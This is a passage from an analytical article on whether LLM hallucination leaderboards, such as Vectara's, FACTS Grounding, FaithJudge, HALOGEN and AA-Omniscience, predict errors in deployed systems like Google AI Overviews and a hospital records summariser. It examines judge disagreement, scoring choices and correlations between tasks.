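The models ranked in nearly the same order under both detectors, but the gaps between their hallucination rates changed. Claude 2's rate was about three times GPT-4's under the first detector and almost ten times under the second. A company that used these rates to estimate how many bad answers its customers would see could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

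Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells software for RAG, the detector that produces the scores, and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Its launch post for the new leaderboard ends by advertising the detector and the correction tool. Vectara's model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, as judged by Vectara's own detector. This makes independent checks more important, though it does not show that the scores are biased.

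Vectara published the old leaderboard's documents and summaries, so outsiders could check the scores. It keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this means outsiders have to trust the detector's results. In its documentation for the old version, Vectara recommended using the hallucination rate alongside other measures, partly because a model could get a perfect score by copying from the document.

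### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google, avoids some of these weaknesses. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests, each about a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. People wrote the requests, which include questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries. In one, the model is given a text on how different courts treat federal marijuana prosecutions and has to say what the First Circuit concluded. This is closer to what the reader in a RAG system does, because the model has to find the relevant part of the document and answer a particular question. But the supplied document always contains the information needed, so the test doesn't cover failed searches.

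FACTS Grounding also checks whether a response meets the request. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the source but does not answer the question. FACTS Grounding counts such a reply as inaccurate, while Vectara's leaderboard would count an equally vague summary as a success.

Three models judge each response, because models tend to favour their own output. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the score was the average percentage of responses they accepted. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 402 responses. The last column applies the judges' error rates to a hypothetical model that grounds 90% of its responses in the document.

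| Judge | Ungrounded responses it accepted | Grounded responses it rejected | Score for a model with a true 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 78% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro comes closest to 90% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The average across the judges is 84%, which depends less on any one judge but is still six points too low. Only 13% of the labelled responses were ungrounded, so the figures in the first column are rough.

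*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the second version, which keeps the same requests but uses updated judges. As with HHEM, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

### The FaithJudge leaderboard

The FaithJudge leaderboard covers the three RAGTruth tasks and the FaithBench articles, so it tests answers to questions and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. Tamber and colleagues combine the results from 511 sources into one hallucination rate, and count responses that fail to do the task as hallucinated. In a later version of the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 6.7% and the updated DeepSeek-R1 with 9.8%.

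The extra tasks change the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B each hallucinated on 32 of the 72 FaithBench articles, so they would tie on those summaries alone. On the business descriptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo hallucinated in 23 of 150 cases and Llama in 77. Their overall hallucination rates were 14.9% and 28.4%.

Hallucination in summaries predicted hallucination in answers better than it predicted hallucination in descriptions. When the paper's 12 models are ranked by how often they hallucinated in each task, the rank correlation is about 0.8 between summaries and answers and about 0.6 between summaries and descriptions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports Vectara's analogy for answers from supplied passages, although 12 models is a small sample and the best two hallucinated in only one answer each.

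The choice of judge again affects the rates more than it affects the models' ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's responses, based on the same 511 sources. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Model judged | By o3-mini | By Gemini 2.0 Flash | By Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
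| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

Llama 4 Maverick came last with all three judges, and none showed a clear bias towards itself. But o3-mini's hallucination rate was 6%, 13% or 18%, depending on the judge.

FaithJudge can be strict. In one example, an article reports that a Chinese chemical plant was originally planned for Xiamen, and that there were no reports of casualties when an explosion hit it in 2013. Grok 3's summary states that the plant moved from Xiamen and that the explosion caused no casualties. FaithJudge flagged both claims. The first is a plain error, since the plant was never in Xiamen, but many readers would accept the second as a fair inference.

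### Whether the leaderboards agree

Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of the ten FaithBench models with one based on human labels of every type of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, Vectara's old leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put six, while a random ranking would get about 22 wrong. The comparison favours FaithJudge for two reasons. Its prompt contains human labels for the same articles, and Bao and colleagues had chosen those articles partly because HHEM and other detectors disagreed about them.

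The two leaderboards mostly agree on a partly newer set of models. The 12 models in the paper form 66 pairs, and FaithJudge and Vectara's August 2025 list rank 57 of those pairs in the same order. The table gives the rates for some of these models and for the updated DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Vectara, old articles | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10.2% |
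| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 7.7% | 9.8% |

The main exception is DeepSeek-R1, which ranks behind all 12 of the other models on Vectara's list but ahead of all but one on FaithJudge. Either HHEM flags something in DeepSeek-R1's summaries that FaithJudge accepts, or the model does well enough on FaithJudge's other tasks to make up for weak summaries. Its overall FaithJudge rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

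FaithJudge's ranking also counts against the idea that reasoning models are generally less faithful, since DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini all did better than GPT-4o. A developer who relied on FaithJudge might choose a reasoning model first, even though Vectara's launch results from late 2025 might have led them to avoid such models altogether.

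## Whether summarisation scores predict other tasks and deployed systems

FaithJudge and Vectara's leaderboard both score text that a model writes from a source. Vectara suggested in 2023 that such scores also indicate a model's overall truthfulness. Whether they do depends on how the same models perform without a source text.

### HALOGEN's nine tasks

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, on nine tasks. The tasks include summarising a news article, rewriting a text in simpler language, writing a biography from memory, and choosing software packages for a program. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

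The models summarised 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into single facts and judged whether the article supported each one. Its judgements matched human labels on 91 of 100 sampled facts. The models also wrote biographies of 682 people, which were checked against Wikipedia using the FActScore method. In both tasks, the hallucination rate is the average share of unsupported facts in a response, excluding refusals. A true statement in a summary therefore counts as a hallucination if the article doesn't support it.

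| Model | Summaries (%) | Simplified texts (%) | Biographies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 7 | 34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 9 | 51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 8 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 10 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 9 | 51 |
| OLMo 7B | 9 | 14 | 62 |
| RedPajama 7B | 46 | 47 | 69 |

The first two columns rank the 14 models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This fits the idea that a model's faithfulness to one supplied text helps predict its faithfulness to another.

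Summarisation scores are a poor guide to how accurately a model writes biographies from memory. GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B both had 3% unsupported facts in their summaries, but in biographies GPT-4 had 13% and Llama 2 13B had 51%. Eight models had 2–4% in summaries, and such similar scores would give a developer little help in choosing one to write from memory. Llama 2 70B's 34% in biographies also makes it look more reliable than it was, because it wrote only 65% of those requested.

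Model rankings on some other tasks were even less related to rankings on summarisation. One task asked models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7411 is a prime number, and give reasons. RedPajama 3B had the lowest hallucination rate on this task, 39%, compared with 86% for GPT-4, but on summaries its rate was 16% and GPT-4's was 3%. The task's design may explain part of this difference. The right answer was "yes" for every prime number question and "no" for the other two kinds, so a tendency to give one answer could make a model's score much better or worse. Alpaca 7B had unsupported content in 70% of its summary facts, but the code it wrote imported no invented packages. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that no single task predicts the others well.

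### Restricted range

The correlation between models' scores on two tasks depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how closely the tasks are related. If all the models have nearly the same hallucination rate on one task, small measurement errors determine their order and the correlation with any other task falls, which statisticians call restricted range. Adding a few very weak models raises the correlation, because they tend to come last on every task.

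Both effects appear in HALOGEN. The rank correlation between models' hallucination rates in summaries and in biographies is 0.79 across all 14 models, but only 0.35 across the eight with rates of 2–4% in summaries. Even the correlation between summaries and simplified texts falls to about 0.6 among those eight.

The high figure for all 14 could come almost entirely from the gap between good and bad models. Suppose that eight good models beat six weak ones on both tasks, and that the order within each group is random. The good models' ranks average 4.5 and the weak models' 11.5, which are 3 below and 4 above the overall average of 7.5. The expected rank correlation is then:

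(8 × 3² + 6 × 4²) ÷ 227.5 = 168 ÷ 227.5 = 0.74

Here 227.5 is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks 1 to 14 and their average. The observed 0.79 is barely higher, so it shows mainly that bad models were bad at both tasks. This gives developers little help in choosing a model, since few of them need a benchmark to choose between models as far apart in quality as GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B.

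The low figure for the eight good models is weak evidence too. GPT-3.5's verdicts differed from human labels on 9% of the sampled facts, and none of the eight had a hallucination rate that high. Their true order on summaries is therefore uncertain, and rounding the published rates to whole percentages leaves many ties. If harder articles had separated these models more clearly, their summarisation scores might have better predicted the accuracy of their biographies.

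### Google's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports grounding scores ranging from 29% to 74% for 15 models from 2025, so restricted range is less of a problem there.

Its parts define success differently. For the grounding score, a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The closed-book score is the share of 2,104 factual questions that a model answers correctly from memory. Google chose questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong and whose answers are in Wikipedia. For the search score, models answer 1,884 questions using the same search tool. Many of the questions take several steps, such as finding which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first.

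The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives the share of closed-book questions each model answered wrongly, calculated by subtracting correct answers and refusals from the total.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Search (%) | Closed-book, correct (%) | Closed-book, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 64 |
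| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 67.9 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 34 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 41 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and correct closed-book answers is 0.28. For example, o3 answered far more closed-book questions correctly than GPT-5 mini but was faithful to its documents much less often. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. This rules out a near-perfect correlation, but one skill could still be useful for predicting the other.

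The correlation also depends on how closed-book answers are scored. GPT-5 mini has one of the lowest scores for correct answers but also the fewest wrong answers, because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. Ranking the models by how rarely they answered wrongly, which is closer to what most people mean by hallucination, raises the correlation with grounding from 0.28 to about 0.4, though that difference is small for 15 models.

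The correlation between grounding and search scores is close to zero (0.04), which seems to count against the idea that grounded tests predict RAG performance. This is largely due to the two Gemini 2.5 models, which came first and second on grounding but 13th and last on search. Without them, the correlation is 0.54. Excluding models after seeing the results is usually bad practice, but it is justifiable here because Google used Gemini models to filter the search questions, which biased the test against these two. Google removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for one set it also removed those that Gemini could answer with standard search tools.

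The grounding scores may be biased in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judged the responses and also ranked second and third. Using judges from two companies limits the effect of a judge favouring its own output, but doesn't remove it.

A developer who relied on summarisation scores could overlook Gemini 3 Pro's strengths on other tasks. A detector flagged 13.6% of the model's summaries of Vectara's new articles, but the model had the best scores for both search and closed-book questions, and its grounding score was only five points below the best.

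### AA-Omniscience and the choice of denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a closed-book test with its own definition of a hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the answers. The rate is:

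*hallucination rate* = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It doesn't measure how often a user who asks a question will get a wrong answer. To find that, one has to multiply by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

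| Model | Correct | Published hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had less than half the knowledge of the other two models but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it usually declined to answer when it lacked the answer.

A model that answers almost every question correctly can still have a high hallucination rate under this formula. On the closed-book questions in the FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong about 22% of the time and declined to answer only 1.4% of the time. Its hallucination rate under the formula would be 94%, although it answered more questions correctly than any other model. GPT-5 mini's rate would be about 20%. These percentages can't be compared with hallucination rates on summaries, where the denominator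 is all the summaries or all the claims in them.

The rate isn't a stable trait of a model either. On the FACTS questions, the same formula gives about 70% for GPT-5 and 81% for Grok 4, the reverse of their order on AA-Omniscience. The two tests use different questions and instructions, and perhaps different reasoning settings. Since the order changes even between two closed-book tests, a summarisation test is unlikely to show which model guesses more.

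### Why models guess

A model that lacks an answer can guess or decline, and the scoring of a test determines which pays better. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *t* points, declining earns nothing, and the model has a probability *q* of guessing right. Then:

*expected score from guessing* = *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*

Most tests count only correct answers, so *t* is 0 and guessing is never worse than declining to answer, even when the guess has a one in a hundred chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues set *t* to 1 in their main score, the Omniscience Index, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above one half. Only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, so nearly all of the models gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones.

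In the FACTS results, o3 beat GPT-5 by about a point on correct closed-book answers, but it almost never declined to answer. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer would reverse their order, with GPT-5 scoring about 25 and o3 about 16.

Jackson and colleagues build on a 2025 argument by Adam Kalai and three co-authors that hallucination persists partly because most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer, which reinforces overconfidence when developers train models further after the first stage. The argument explains errors on questions that a model can't answer. It applies much less to summaries, where the document supplies the facts. Training a model to decline questions it can't answer could greatly reduce its closed-book errors without changing its summaries much.

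### HalluHard with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long answers in law, medicine, research and programming. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions, and another model then asks two follow-ups. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source can't be verified or doesn't support it.

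One model, for example, wrote that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper, but the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time. In programming, where citations are rare, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, function or installation command. The overall rate averages the four fields, so it mixes programming's per-response rate with per-claim rates from the other three.

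| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four fields | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| Research: reference fails | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Research: content not supported by reference | 73.8 | 51.6 | 83.9 | 29.5 |
| Programming, per response | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

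The 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 counts both false claims and true claims with misremembered references. Because references are hard to remember, fewer than 60% of its claims may have been false.

With search, invented references mostly disappeared, but claims that went beyond their references remained common. These errors resemble unfaithful summaries, so a grounded test should be more relevant to the results with search than to those without. But the systems also had to find and open their own sources. Fan and colleagues note that models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and that GPT models cited research papers more often while Claude cited more encyclopaedias. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from differences in the sources they read.

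Search also changed which model did better. GPT-5.2 had the lower average without search, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower average with it. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer who used the closed-book results to choose between these two for a search product would have picked the worse one.

People checked the judge's decisions on about 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with 97% of its decisions about references but only 88% of its decisions about content, so the content figures are less certain.

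A summarisation test with one document and one reply also can't detect errors that a model repeats because it made them earlier in a conversation. In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later.

Fan and colleagues also doubt that grounded tests cleanly measure a tendency to hallucinate, because whether a model keeps to a supplied text depends heavily on its ability to follow the instruction to do so. This is a good objection to using summaries to measure overall truthfulness, but it has less force for RAG, where keeping to the supplied text when told to is a large part of the task.

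### Misreading and guessing

The weak link between summaries and closed-book answers makes more sense once the errors are separated by cause. As a simplification:

*unsupported claims in summaries* = *m* + *x*

*wrong closed-book answers* = (1 − *k*) × *g*

In a summary, *m* is the share of claims that misrepresent the document, and *x* is the share that add something not in it. For closed-book questions, *k* is the share the model answers correctly. Of the remaining questions, *g* is the share it answers wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer. AA-Omniscience uses *g* as its hallucination rate.

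The first formula does not depend directly on how much the model knows. Any connection has to come from *x* and *g*, if models that add details to summaries are also the ones that guess.

In HALOGEN, *x* was a small part of the total for the better models. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by models that did reasonably well on the task, and classed 83% as misreadings of the article and 17% as additions. Wrong names and wrong relations between them were common. For a model with 3% unsupported claims, that mix would make *m* about 2.5% and *x* about 0.5%. Even if *x* followed *g* perfectly, doubling *x* would raise the summary rate by only half a percentage point, which the judge could easily miss.

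This is the opposite of the older results on BBC articles, where additions far outnumbered misreadings. Models had improved by then, but the CNN/DailyMail summaries also encourage more copying, so the change can't all be attributed to better models.

Closed-book errors have their own causes. Ravichander and colleagues searched large public text collections that were used as training data, or that stood in for it where the real data was secret. Models often gave the wrong university for a US senator even though the collection included a Wikipedia article with the right one. Models also invented software packages. For each of eight models, between 38% and 72% of the distinct invented names appeared somewhere in the collection, for example as a file inside someone's own project. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact from its training data or repeat a name out of context, but neither problem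 need arise when it summarises an article that gives the facts.

### The case for a shared tendency

The same tendency to add plausible details where evidence is missing may nonetheless contribute to errors in both settings, as PaLM Chat's summary about Veeru Devgan suggested. Some of HALOGEN's results support this view for weaker models. OLMo 7B wrote 11 of the 17 additions found in the sample of summary errors. When Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 more of its errors, 46% were additions, often of dates or times. It also had unsupported facts in 62% of its biography content, one of the highest rates. In simplified texts, about half of the sampled errors inserted new information, even though the sample came from the better models. Good models may add little to news summaries because the task rarely calls for new information, whereas explaining a difficult passage calls for it more often.

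The FACTS results only loosely fit the same view. Grounding was slightly more closely related to avoiding wrong answers than to knowing the right ones, as we would expect if some models are generally more cautious. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 swapped places between two closed-book tests, so caution seems to depend a good deal on the questions and the prompt.

A better test would leave out misreadings and compare each model's rate of additions in summaries with how often it guesses on questions it can't answer. HALOGEN's 100 labelled statements came from about ten models, so there are too few to estimate a rate for each model. Until someone collects enough labels, the shared tendency is a reasonable explanation for some errors, especially by weaker models, but it doesn't justify treating a low hallucination rate in summaries as evidence of general truthfulness.

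### Google's AI Overviews

A deployed product combines a model with retrieval, live data and real users' questions. The largest audit here is of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. More than half of the searches were about sport, so the sample doesn't represent Google searches in general.

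Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
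| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page dates it to 2023) |

About one claim in nine was therefore unsupported. Additions outnumbered contradictions by 2.6 to 1, almost the opposite of the errors in HALOGEN's summaries.

The 11% probably overstates the model's own errors. The audit did not cover pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers were another problem, because Google takes live figures from its own data and the cited pages had changed by the time of the audit. More than half the claims in the climate category failed for this reason, while about 5% of health claims failed.

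Two human annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and ended up agreeing with 98. They found no false alarms among the 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported. That is a better record than most judges have, but the annotators looked at the same matched passages as Grok, so they might have missed support elsewhere. The program that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, and nobody knows whether the missed facts were more or less reliable than the rest.

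Vectara's leaderboard counts whole summaries, so comparing this audit with it requires counting whole overviews. Only 41.9% of the overviews with checkable claims had every claim supported, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim. On Vectara's new articles, the detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Google uses a custom Gemini model for the overviews, so neither figure directly predicts their error rate. The audit also used a different judge, and Vectara's detector may miss a single unsupported claim in a summary. Still, using Gemini's summarisation scores to estimate how often the overviews contain errors would have given a figure that was far too low.

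A summarisation test could have predicted that some claims would contradict their sources. It would have been little use for predicting claims added to what the cited pages say, because Google can draw on data that isn't in those pages and can cite pages that don't cover the whole answer. More credible sources would not necessarily help, since Xu and colleagues found that credibility had little to do with how faithfully the overviews represented their sources.

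A grounding rate can leave out many of a system's statements, as an audit of medical overviews found. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HallOumi, a detector with 8 billion parameters, to check statements against the pages cited for them. It could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements. The others had no citation or could not be settled because a cited page was unavailable. One unsupported statement told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. A parent reading that overview would also have read uncited statements, which a grounding rate does not cover.

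### A hospital records assistant

IP Insights, a tool from the electronic health records supplier Epic, summarises a hospital patient's notes. Its task is much closer to a summarisation test than a search engine's is. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who studied the tool across seven hospitals.

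Researchers built an automated detector that splits summaries into small units of content. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven of the roughly 60 units in an average summary.

Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, which an automated flag alone can't establish. Physicians had checked the detector on 295 units from five other summaries and agreed with it on all but nine (96.95%). If the detector was wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate would be between about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 15%, if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to put much trust in even that range.

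Asgari and colleagues found a much lower rate in another study of clinical text. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written under 18 different set-ups, and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap, because counting by sentence should normally give a higher rate than counting by smaller facts. That leaves differences in the systems, the source material and the judges, whose effects can't be separated using these two studies. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care, so even a low rate could be harmful.

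A score from a public leaderboard might have given a rough idea of how often the hospital tool would misstate a note. It could not have predicted that the tool would use an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, because a summarisation test gives the model the whole document. A summary can be faithful to the notes it used and still leave out an allergy recorded in another note. Most leaderboards also have the model summarise each document only once, so they don't measure how much its summaries vary. When Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

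### Comparing models inside one product

These audits of deployed products show how far a product's error rate can be from a leaderboard's, but not whether the leaderboard ranks models correctly for that product. Each audit covers one system as its owner had set it up, so it produces no ranking to compare with the leaderboard's.

To test whether summarisation scores predict how models perform in a deployed system, someone would have to put several models into the same product, keep the search, documents and instructions fixed, and check the answers with the same judge. HalluHard comes closest, with two models that search the web, but each model chose its own sources. A company with a RAG system can run this test more easily than most outside researchers, because it can give each candidate model the same stored questions and retrieved passages. If the resulting ranking matches the summarisation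 ranking, the company can use the cheaper summarisation test to narrow down future candidates. It would need to repeat the comparison when it changes its documents or its retriever.
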